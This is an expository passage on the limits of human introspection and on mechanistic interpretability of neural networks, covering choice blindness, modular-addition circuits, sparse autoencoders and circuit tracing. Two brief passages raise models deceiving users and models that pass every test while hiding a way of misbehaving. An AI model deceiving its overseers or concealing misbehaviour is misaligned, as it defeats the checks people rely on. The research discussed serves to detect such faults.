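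People can also fail to notice what helped them solve a problem. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. Many were stuck until Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds of this hint, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also gave some people a useless hint before the useful one, and all of them credited the useless hint.

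Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked for a reason look for a plausible cause rather than consulting a memory of the process. If so, an outsider who knows the same culture should find the same causes plausible. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with an application for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged the applicant and then estimated how each fact had influenced their judgments. Observers who had not read the application guessed how such facts would influence their own judgments.

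The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no such relation. The "true effect" of a fact is the difference between the average judgment of readers who were told it and the average judgment of readers who were not.

| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
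| How likeable | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic to clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How intelligent | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everyone knows that good academic results are supposed to count. The observers were just as accurate there, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a correct report is no evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

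These results are weaker than they look. Each correlation rests on only five pairs of averages. Each reader also saw only one version of the file, so to report a true effect she would have had to know how much she would have liked the applicant if the file had not mentioned the spilled coffee. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller reanalysed the data in 1978 and found clear evidence that readers had some access to their own mental processes.

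Similarly, in the stocking experiment, about 13 of the 52 people would have chosen the pair on the right by chance even if position had no influence. Some of those who denied its influence were therefore probably correct, and nobody can tell which. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the experiment did not test introspection of the decision process, because the experimenters asked about the psychological causes of that process. A shopper might be well aware of comparing the stockings and settling on a pair without knowing what caused the choice. This defends introspection as a source of knowledge about the process but not about its causes, which are usually what people want to know when they ask "why?"

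Nisbett and Wilson did not claim to have shown that people can never report their mental processes accurately. They mentioned that interrupting people during a decision, or coaching them beforehand, might make their reports more accurate.

### A shovel for the chicken shed

Researchers who study people with a "split brain" can sometimes be sure what caused a person's behaviour in an individual case. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of some patients' brains. A picture flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right half of the brain, and a picture flashed to the right reaches only the left half, which controls speech in most people.

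In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a snowy scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, then asked him to point to related pictures among several in front of him. His right hand, which the left half of the brain controls, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. The shovel went with the snow. But when they asked him why he had chosen it and the chicken, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed.

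This is confabulation, a sincere but false account of why one did something. The half of his brain that controlled speech had no information about the snow, so the right answer about the shovel would have been "I don't know". Gazzaniga proposed that the left half of the brain contains an "interpreter", a system that constantly makes up explanations for what a person does and feels.

The case of P.S. shows that a person can invent a reason without noticing that he lacks the real one. It does not show how often people with intact brains do this, because surgery had cut the usual route for the information to reach his speech. Johansson and Hall wanted a way to catch ordinary people giving reasons for something they had not done.

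### Reasons for a choice nobody made

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people each saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the face they found more attractive in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

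After excluding two people who had seen through the trick, the researchers examined 354 switches. People noticed 46 of the switches (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting those that came out in interviews afterwards. They did no better when the two faces looked less alike. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84% believed that they would have noticed a switch. Johansson and Hall call the failure to notice a switch "choice blindness".

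Some people justified their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Such a reason can't have produced the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, for example that she was smiling, although the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons given for switched and unswitched faces. In 2006, Johansson and colleagues analysed a second study, of 80 people, and also found very few differences in wording.

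A true report and an invented one can use the same words, so the similarity shows only that a listener can't tell them apart. It doesn't show that people also confabulated the reasons they gave for their real choices, a possibility the researchers mention as a radical reading.

A more basic doubt is whether people really failed to notice the switch. Detection rates have varied in later studies, from 18% for sad faces in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* to 40.5% in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, only about 10% of adolescents showed at the time that they had noticed, but more than half did when questioned afterwards. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that people report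 a switch more often when the experimenter seems unreliable. Perhaps many people notice but are too polite or unsure of themselves to mention it.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* supports this suspicion with measurements of pupil size. People's pupils widened after a switch whether or not they reported it, and the researchers conclude that people mostly detect the switch but hesitate to report it. If they are right, many of the supposed confabulations were insincere, and so were not confabulations. However, wider pupils do not prove that people consciously noticed the switch, since the brain can respond to a mismatch that the person is unaware of.

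Politeness also does not easily explain why the trick can change what people like, so at least some people seem to have believed their own explanations. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a study in Singapore, people noticed 16.9% of switches at the time. For some minutes afterwards, their preferences moved towards the faces they had been led to believe they chose, but the change did not last for days or weeks.

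### How a zip works

People can also misjudge how well they understand things such as helicopters and bicycles. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured this "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they taught people to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow and deep understanding. People then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a tin opener, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of them work. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

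People rated their own understanding lower after they had tried to explain. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as the names of capital cities, for the plots of films, or for procedures such as cooking pasta, so people weren't equally overconfident about everything.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that one source of the illusion is the ambiguity of "How does this work?", which can mean how to use a device or how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who uses a zip every day can answer the first question and may think they have answered the second. Scientists can have the illusion too, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that it may grow when people count what they could look up as something they know.

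A person who feels that she understands something can check, as in the experiment, by writing down how it works and seeing where she gets stuck. She learns more about her understanding from this than from the feeling.

### Thinking aloud

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended self-reports in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that psychologists had lumped together very different ways of collecting them. People can report what they are attending to while they do a task, or immediately after a short one. They are much less reliable when they are questioned later, or about reasons they never considered at the time. The passers-by had probably never thought about the position of the stockings, so they had nothing to remember when the interviewer asked.

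Ericsson and Simon recommend asking people to speak their thoughts as they come, without explaining or justifying them. This should slow people down a little but not change how they think. Simon and Allen Newell had used the method on a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

```
   D O N A L D
 + G E R A L D
 -------------
   R O B E R T
```

Newell and Simon told a student that D was 5 and recorded him as he worked. He saw that 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 and there is a 1 to carry. The next column adds two Ls and the 1. Two Ls make an even number, so R must be odd. Newell and Simon could write a program to solve the puzzle and check whether it reached its intermediate results in the same order as the student.

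Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies in 2011 and found that thinking aloud made almost no difference to performance on average, whereas asking people to explain themselves tended to improve it. This removes one objection to the method, but it does not show that the reports are complete. The student's recording shows which facts he used and in what order, but not how he recognised that two Ls make an even number.

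### What people know about their choices

The best recent evidence in favour of introspection is about choices between things with several attributes. Suppose that a woman compares two homes and cares about size with a weight of 0.75 and about the kitchen with a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.8 and 0.1. Their totals are:

A: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.555

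B: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.62

She chooses B. If the two weights were swapped, she would choose A. From enough of her choices, a researcher can work out her weights without asking her, and then compare them with the weights she reports.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, did this in three studies of 300 people each. Each person made 100 choices, between homes to rent in two studies and between films in the third. Each option had nine attributes. The researchers also allowed for three shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute. Only 40% of the people added up weighted scores like those above, though earlier research had assumed that everyone did.

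The average correlations between reported and calculated weights were 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. Around half of those choosing homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Between 35% and 47% of people correctly identified which shortcuts they had used, if any, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, and only three people predicted 0.80 or higher.

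Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's own test. They showed each observer in a new group all the choices one person had made, and paid the observers for working out that person's weights accurately. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the 0.80 and 0.57 of the people who had made the choices. This was a harder test of self-knowledge than the job application study, whose observers had only a general description. The people who made the choices evidently knew something about them that the observers could not work out from the choices alone.

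People who know what influenced their choice may not have learned it by introspection. A woman might remember that she has always hated small homes and infer that size mattered. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, since people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. They also found that accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and that people who considered themselves introspective were not reliably more accurate.

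The conditions favoured accurate reports. People saw the attributes in a table, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and were told to pay attention to how they chose. Every attribute was also a sensible reason for choosing a home or a film. The results therefore do not contradict the stockings experiment, where the cause was something hardly anyone would consider a reason.

A later student thesis on food choices was less encouraging. Farber (2026) found that only 12.9% of 471 people gave rankings that agreed at the top with what their choices implied. But each person made only 27 choices among foods with nine attributes. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations had shown that they needed a large number. Some of the disagreement in Farber's results may therefore come from poor estimates of what people's choices implied.

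### Why access might be partial

In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that we read our own minds in much the same way as we read other people's. A man who sees his wife put on a coat and pick up her keys concludes that she has decided to go out. Carruthers thinks the man uses the same mental system to work out what he himself has decided. In his own case, the system also receives his feelings, mental images and inner speech, but it has no direct access to his decisions or judgments.

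This accounts well for P.S., who interpreted what his left hand did much as a bystander might have. It is also compatible with Morris and colleagues' results, because a woman who hears herself think "too small" has evidence that no observer has. Other philosophers, such as Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, hold that people have a separate mechanism for detecting their own mental states. Their view also allows for confabulation, if people sometimes guess when the mechanism detects nothing.

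A better test would be a thought that occurs without words, images or feelings. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that goes off at random and asks what was in their experience just before the beep. Some report definite thoughts of this kind. Carruthers has to treat these reports as quick interpretations that do not feel like interpretations. The reports alone probably cannot show whether he is right.

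Eric Schwitzgebel is more pessimistic than Nisbett and Wilson, because he thinks people are also unreliable about the contents of their minds. Many people believe they see most of the scene in front of them clearly. But if they stare straight ahead while a friend slowly brings a playing card in from the side, they cannot make out its suit until it is surprisingly close to the centre of their vision. He also points out that people disagree about whether thinking has an experience of its own, apart from images and inner speech, and that careful attention does not settle the disagreement.

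The card shows that people can be wrong about something as familiar as their own vision, but also how they can correct themselves with a friend's help. Nobody has a similar check for whether thought has its own kind of experience. Schwitzgebel's examples are therefore a good reason to distrust general claims about what experience is like, but less reason to distrust someone who reports that she has just thought of the number fifteen.

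The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a theory of why a brain would describe itself inaccurately. To move an arm well, the brain keeps a rough model of the arm's position and how it will respond, which leaves out the chemistry of the muscles. Graziano proposes that the brain controls attention in a similar way, using a self-model he calls the "attention schema". This model represents what attention is on and what attention is likely to do next, but leaves out the neurons and the competition between their signals, because those details would not help with control. On his theory, people who introspect report what this model contains, so they describe awareness as something without physical parts that takes hold of objects, rather than as a process in the brain.

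In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano trained an artificial agent to follow a moving ball with a spotlight of attention. The agent learned the task well when it had a simple representation of where its spotlight was, and did badly without one. This supports the claim that a simplified model of attention helps to control it, but does not show that such a model produces people's beliefs about awareness. The theory is also less relevant to why shoppers give the wrong reasons for choosing stockings.

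The brain doesn't have enough memory to hold a complete model of itself, but a simplified model need not be false. The one-line rule for the timer in *Donkey Kong* leaves out every logic gate and still gives the right time for 21 levels. Similarly, a self-model used for control could be reliable about what a person is attending to or trying to do, but misleading about how her brain does it.

### Checking what a person reports

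A person's report of their own thinking can give a psychologist a hypothesis that would be hard to reach from behaviour alone. Two women may both add 27 and 48 and answer 75, but one says she carried and the other says she added 50 to 27 and took away 2. The psychologist can then test whether they really used these methods.

If the first woman carries, she should be slower at 27 + 48 than at 21 + 48, which needs no carry. If she forgets the carry in 27 + 48, she will answer 65. The second woman uses the same steps for both sums, so they should take her about the same time. If she forgets to subtract the 2 in 27 + 48, she will answer 77. Times and mistakes that fit these predictions would support the women's reports.

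Introspection is a poor way to identify the causes of one's own choices, especially when the cause does not look like a reason. A shopper who wants to know whether position affects what she buys will not find out by asking herself why she liked the pair of stockings on the right. She could have a friend shuffle identical pairs many times and record the position of the one she picks each time.

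## Reverse-engineering a neural network whose every number is known

A psychologist checking how a woman adds 27 and 48 has to rely on her response times and mistakes, because nobody can record every neuron in her brain. Researchers studying an artificial neural network can read every weight and activation, and can change one number and run the network again. Mechanistic interpretability is research that uses this access to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations.

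Knowing every number in a neural network explains little about how it works. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) repeat the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of a network to a compiled program, which a machine can run but which no longer contains the programmer's names for things. Someone with only the bytes of *Donkey Kong* would find numbers moving between registers and nothing labelled "timer" or "level", and a trained network never had such names.

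In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe the usual procedure as a cycle. Researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guesses against the network's behaviour. If a guess fails, they change it or divide the network differently. The first difficulty is choosing the parts.

### Why single neurons are poor parts

The obvious place to start is the single unit, usually called a neuron, and this sometimes works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that in 2015 and 2016 researchers found neurons in text-reading networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons respond to several things with no obvious connection. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic, and any single label for one of them will be wrong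 much of the time.

A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, and the network represents it as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activations can be negative, and has to represent three topics:

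| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Cookery | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Football | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A text in French gives activations of 1 and 0. The next layer computes a score for each topic by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in that topic's row and adding the results. It gets 1 for French, −0.5 for cookery and −0.5 for football. Replacing negative numbers with zero gives the correct answer, 1 for French and 0 for the other two, so two neurons have carried three features. Neuron 1 changes with all three topics, so no single label fits it.

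Features that share neurons can interfere with each other. A French recipe gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, and the next layer gets about 0.5 for French and 0.5 for cookery, which is half strength for each. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for many more directions that hardly interfere with one another. Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis.

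### Adding on a clock face

The best-known network that researchers have reverse-engineered is a small transformer that does only one thing, addition modulo 113. It gives the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113, so the answer for 100 + 50 is 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It has 512 neurons and more than 220,000 weights, and was trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

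It soon got those pairs right but did badly on the rest, as a program with a stored table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking". The network had evidently found a better method than a stored table, and Nanda and his colleagues wanted to identify it.

Clocks are a familiar example of the same kind of sum. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because clocks add modulo 12. Each hour is 30° round the dial, so a person could add 10 and 3 by adding 300° and 90° to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°. A network can't turn a dial, but it can multiply and add, and that is enough if it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. Two identities from school trigonometry do the rest:

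cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 10 o'clock, the cosine is 0.5 and the sine is −0.866. For 3, they are 0 and 1. The first identity gives 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866, and the second gives −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, or 1 o'clock.

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

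1. It turns the numbers *a* and *b* into cosines and sines of angles on a circle with 113 positions.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score, the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is zero or a full number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

With only one circle, neighbouring positions would be about 3.2° apart, and the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the correct one. The network therefore uses five circles at once. A step from one number to the next moves 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 positions round, depending on the circle. An answer that is eight too high lands next to the correct one on the first circle and scores 0.998 there, but on the second it is almost opposite and scores −0.990. If all five circles count equally, the correct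 answer totals 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

### How they checked

Researchers could easily have read a description this neat into the numbers. Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the numbers the network uses to represent its inputs. They found only six frequencies of substantial size, and later parts of the network used five of them. They then found that ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle, captured almost all of the neurons' effect on the output scores. The formula in the third step accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores for all possible sums.

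The waves in the network could still be a by-product, like the rhythms that repeated work produced in the microprocessor. Changing the network gives better evidence. When the researchers removed any of the five frequencies from the output scores, the network did much worse. When they removed everything except those frequencies, its error fell by 70%, so the parts the account leaves out were slightly harmful noise. Replacing the activations of 433 neurons with values calculated from sines and cosines raised the error by only 3%, and the network got just as many sums right.

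The account also explained why the network improved so suddenly. Nanda and colleagues measured how well it did at each stage of training using only the five frequencies, and using everything except them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. It then gradually built the circles until about pass 9,400, but its answers to unseen sums stayed bad because the memorised answers still interfered. Training also constantly pushed the weights to be smaller, and the circles needed less weight than the memorised table, so the network eventually lost the table. Its scores on unseen sums improved suddenly only in this last phase.

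The researchers acknowledged the limits of their analysis, which took a great deal of work by hand and covered one small network with one task. The remaining 79 neurons did not fit a single frequency well. The second step, in which the network somehow multiplies cosines and sines, turned out to be more complicated than it looked.

### Clocks, pizzas and remainders

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found some that did not seem to multiply. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention normally controls how much information comes from each earlier word or number. Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, so the network always weighted both numbers equally. Such a network can easily average two points but has no obvious way to multiply their coordinates.

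The averages are enough to find the sum. On a clock face, the point halfway between 12 and 1 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. The point halfway between 5 and 8 lies at 195°, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. Both pairs add up to 1 modulo 12, and so does every other pair whose midpoint is on that line. If the network doubles the angle, 15° becomes 30° and 195° becomes 390°, which is also 30°. Zhong and colleagues named this the pizza algorithm, because each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices, and gave the name "clock" to the method Nanda had described.

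The pizza method has a weakness that a clock would not have. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums. Using several circles helps, because numbers opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers left the network with one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. On a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99.18% of the variation in the output scores, compared with 75.41% for the clock formula.

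*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues still hadn't found out how the neurons double angles. They had only confirmed the doubling by trying every input. The paper's answer is that the neurons perform numerical integration, with each one contributing a strip to an approximate area under a curve.

Researchers hope that similar networks learn similar things, so that what they find in one will help with the next. That hope would be weakened if a network could learn either of two unrelated methods from the same data. Two papers from 2025 argue that the two methods are in fact related. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both as approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose someone is looking for a number from 0 to 90 and knows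 that it leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first clue allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 satisfies both. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, as 91 can into 7 and 13, but each circle still gives a rough clue. The neurons for a circle are active for answers close together on it, and the network picks the answer that fits the clues from all the circles. McCracken and colleagues also prove that the number of circles a network needs grows only slowly with the size of the numbers, and they found this in networks trained with many different settings.

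In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded one of Zhong's own trained clock networks. They found that the inputs to its neurons formed a filled disc, as in a pizza network, whereas in a true clock the points for all the sums would lie on the rim of the circle. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these inputs. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

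This leaves part of the 2023 account intact. Nanda and colleagues measured what the network computes by the end of the neuron layer, and the later papers agree that it places numbers on circles and scores answers by cosines. They disagree about how it gets from the circles to the scores. Similarly, an engineer could be right that a calculator adds column by column but wrong about which gates produce the carry. Whether the networks use one method or two also depends on the level of description. "Combine rough clues from several circles" fits every case but leaves out the difference that Zhong found.

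In 2026, after three years of work on a task that most people can do in their heads, researchers were still studying the middle step. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler network that adds modulo 23. Each of its 512 neurons uses a single frequency and gives a noisy answer, but the neurons that share a frequency have waves shifted by evenly spread amounts. When the network adds their outputs, the errors largely cancel and the correct answer wins, as in a majority vote. The paper also explains that each neuron ends up with one frequency because several compete in it during training, and the one that happened to start out strongest and best aligned wins.

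### Dictionaries for language models

Language models have billions of weights, and nobody knows in advance what formulas to look for. Researchers start by trying to undo superposition. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions:

1. The researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one layer.
2. They train the second network to rebuild each set of activations by adding together a few entries from a long dictionary. They penalise it for rebuilding inaccurately and for using many entries.
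3. They look at the texts on which an entry is most active, and give it a label.
4. They turn the entry up or down inside the language model and see whether its output changes as the label would suggest.

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. One entry was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers held the entry at a very high level, the model produced text claiming to be the bridge. This was striking evidence that the entry was related to the bridge and that the model's later layers used it.

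The dictionary's entries may not match the features the model itself uses. In the example with two neurons, the second network could describe a French recipe with two entries, "French" and "cookery". If the dictionary also had an entry for French recipes, the network could use that one alone and incur a smaller penalty. The dictionary might therefore contain "French recipes" even if the model only represents the two topics separately. Barez and colleagues list related problems. Some entries never become active, some are duplicates, some broad features split into narrow ones, and a second training run from a different random start can produce a different dictionary. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, cite a series of studies that found sparse autoencoders unreliable.

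### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A dictionary shows what a model represents at one point, but not how the model computed it. To learn that, researchers need to find the circuit, a set of connected features that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers published a method for tracing circuits in language models and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024.

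A transformer's two main components are attention layers, which move information between words, and neuron layers, which then process it at each word. The researchers trained a "transcoder" to replace the neuron layers, using dictionary entries instead of neurons. A transcoder predicts a neuron layer's output from its input, whereas a sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it is given. In their version, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.

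Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes two ways of using the transcoder. A full replacement model substitutes the transcoder for all the neuron layers without correcting its errors. A local replacement model is built for a single prompt and adds back the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the original layers, so it gives exactly the same answer as the original model. The researchers also freeze attention as it was on that prompt. The features then affect one another only through multiplication and addition, so the researchers can calculate how much each feature contributed to every later one. If one feature has an activation of 4 and its connection to another has a strength of 0.5, it contributes 2.

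They draw the results as an attribution graph. Each word in the prompt, active feature, leftover error and likely answer is a node, and arrows show how nodes contribute to one another. The full graph is too large to read, so they delete the arrows that matter least and group features with similar meanings.

The introductory example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answers "Austin". The graph shows that "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features for naming a capital. Both groups then activate features for saying "Austin". There is also a weaker, direct path from Dallas to Austin. The model could have relied on such a path alone, since the two cities often appear together in writing.

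The graph is a hypothesis about the model, because the researchers drew it from the replacement. They tested it on the model itself by suppressing the Texas features and putting California features in their place. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, but the model now answered "Sacramento". This answer would be unlikely if the model had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers also traced how the model adds and compared this with its own description of how it adds.

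### What the graphs leave out

The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were among the successes. A person needed several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. Even a successful graph covers only one prompt, so it shows how the model got from Dallas to Austin in that prompt, but not how it answers questions about capitals in general.

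The replacement is also an imperfect copy. *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' summary of the method, reports that the best full replacement chose the same next word as the original on 50% of prompts. The local version always matches the original, but only because the researchers add back the errors, which no one has explained. Because the method also freezes attention, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why attention fetched that information.

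*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a more specific problem in a toy network with known workings. This kind of transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, and the preference for using few features encouraged it to do so. Its outputs were correct, but it didn't compute them the way the network did. An error like this would tend to hide the step through Texas rather than invent it, but it might make the direct path from Dallas to Austin look more important than it is.

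Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia presents their work. But models have grown more capable much faster than researchers have learned to explain them. Barez and colleagues call the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap", and warn that it may widen.

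### Networks with fewer connections

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start, instead of untangling it afterward. One such method in the survey by Barez and colleagues is weight-sparse training, which forces nearly all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers this way on computer code. One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. The circuit they found is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another detects which kind it is. Attention then copies the kind from the opening mark to the end of the text, and the network produces the matching mark. The circuit still did the task when the researchers deleted the rest of the network, and the network failed when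 they removed the circuit's few connections.

This is much closer to the engineer's account of the calculator than the Dallas graph is, because the parts are the network's own, not a replacement's. But a weight-sparse network needs far more computing than an ordinary one to reach the same ability, so nobody has built a leading language model this way. The method may show how a simple network closes quotation marks without showing how Claude or GPT does it.

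### All of it or enough of it

Researchers disagree about what to aim for. Barez and colleagues distinguish six orientations in the field. The sharpest contrast is between "ambitious" interpretability, which seeks a complete account of the mechanisms, and "pragmatic" interpretability, which seeks partial accounts that help with particular problems. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that most current research covers only fragments of the goal of reverse-engineering a network, so the case for ambitious interpretability rests more on hope than on results so far.

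Nanda, who reverse-engineered the network that adds, now favours the pragmatic approach. Late in 2025 his team at Google DeepMind announced that it was turning away from complete reverse-engineering. The team prefers to start with a practical problem, such as detecting when a model is deceiving its user. It then finds a smaller version on which it can measure progress, and tries the simplest method first. If reading the model's written reasoning works, the team doesn't need a dictionary of features. Gao has defended the ambitious aim of complete reverse-engineering, and regards the weight-sparse circuits as a sign of progress towards it.

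Holtzman and Tan doubt that looking inside a model should have priority. They think researchers inspect weights and neurons partly because they can, even when this yields "little actionable understanding". They point out that people discovered many of the most important facts about language models by giving the models carefully chosen text. One such study found that GPT-4 could decode a message in a simple cipher but had trouble encoding one. They suggest that if we met an intelligent alien species, we would learn things by playing cards with them that would be hard to learn by dissecting them.

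We could learn from the card games what the aliens do, and often when they fail, but games are a slow way to rule something out. The rule for the *Donkey Kong* timer fails on level 22, yet any number of games on the first 21 levels would have confirmed it. A model that behaves well in every test could fail later in the same way. A partial account is enough for correcting a known fault, because we can check whether the fault has gone. To know that a model has no hidden way of misbehaving, we need an account with no important gaps, and at present nobody can give one for a large model. This is a good reason to want the ambitious programme to succeed, though not evidence that it will. The pragmatists can fairly reply that an incomplete account which looks complete may be worse than none.

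### Whether a mechanism could show understanding

The results of taking neural networks apart bear on whether the networks understand anything, though researchers rarely do this work to answer that question. In 2025 the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz used such results to distinguish three kinds of understanding that a language model might have.

The simplest kind of understanding is conceptual. A model has it if one feature connects the many ways in which something can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature connects the bridge's name in different languages with pictures of it. The next kind, understanding the state of the world, requires the connections between features to match the facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas, and to change when the facts do. The most demanding kind is principled understanding, which a model reaches when it stops relying on a collection of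 memorised facts and develops a circuit that connects them.

The network that adds modulo 113 is a clear example of the third kind. It began with something like a table and ended with a few circles on which every sum is a case of the same relation. It used them to answer about 8,900 sums it had not been trained on, and the experiments that removed frequencies show that it relied on them. If understanding means grasping how things are related and using that grasp in new cases, the network has some, but very little. A child who understands clocks can add three numbers or switch to a 24-hour clock. The network can do neither, because it has no input for a third number and all its circles have 113 positions. Someone who thinks, as Searle came to, that understanding requires a conscious sense of meaning will not accept even this much, and evidence about the network's circuits is unlikely to change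 their mind.

Beckmann and Queloz also note that models often use several mechanisms side by side for the same task. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have linked Dallas to Austin both directly and through Texas, so a correct answer does not show which mechanism produced it. They conclude that even if language models have forms of understanding, their minds work differently from ours, and that studying how they work is more useful than arguing over whether they understand.

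People also mix memory with calculation. The woman who added 27 and 48 remembered that seven and eight make fifteen, and worked out the rest by carrying. We still say she understands addition, but we would deny it if she had to give up, or went badly wrong, whenever she could not remember an answer. To judge a model in the same way, researchers would have to find out which mechanism takes over when it has no memorised answer, and they have so far done this for very few of the things that language models can do.

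## When a simplified account of a network is true to it

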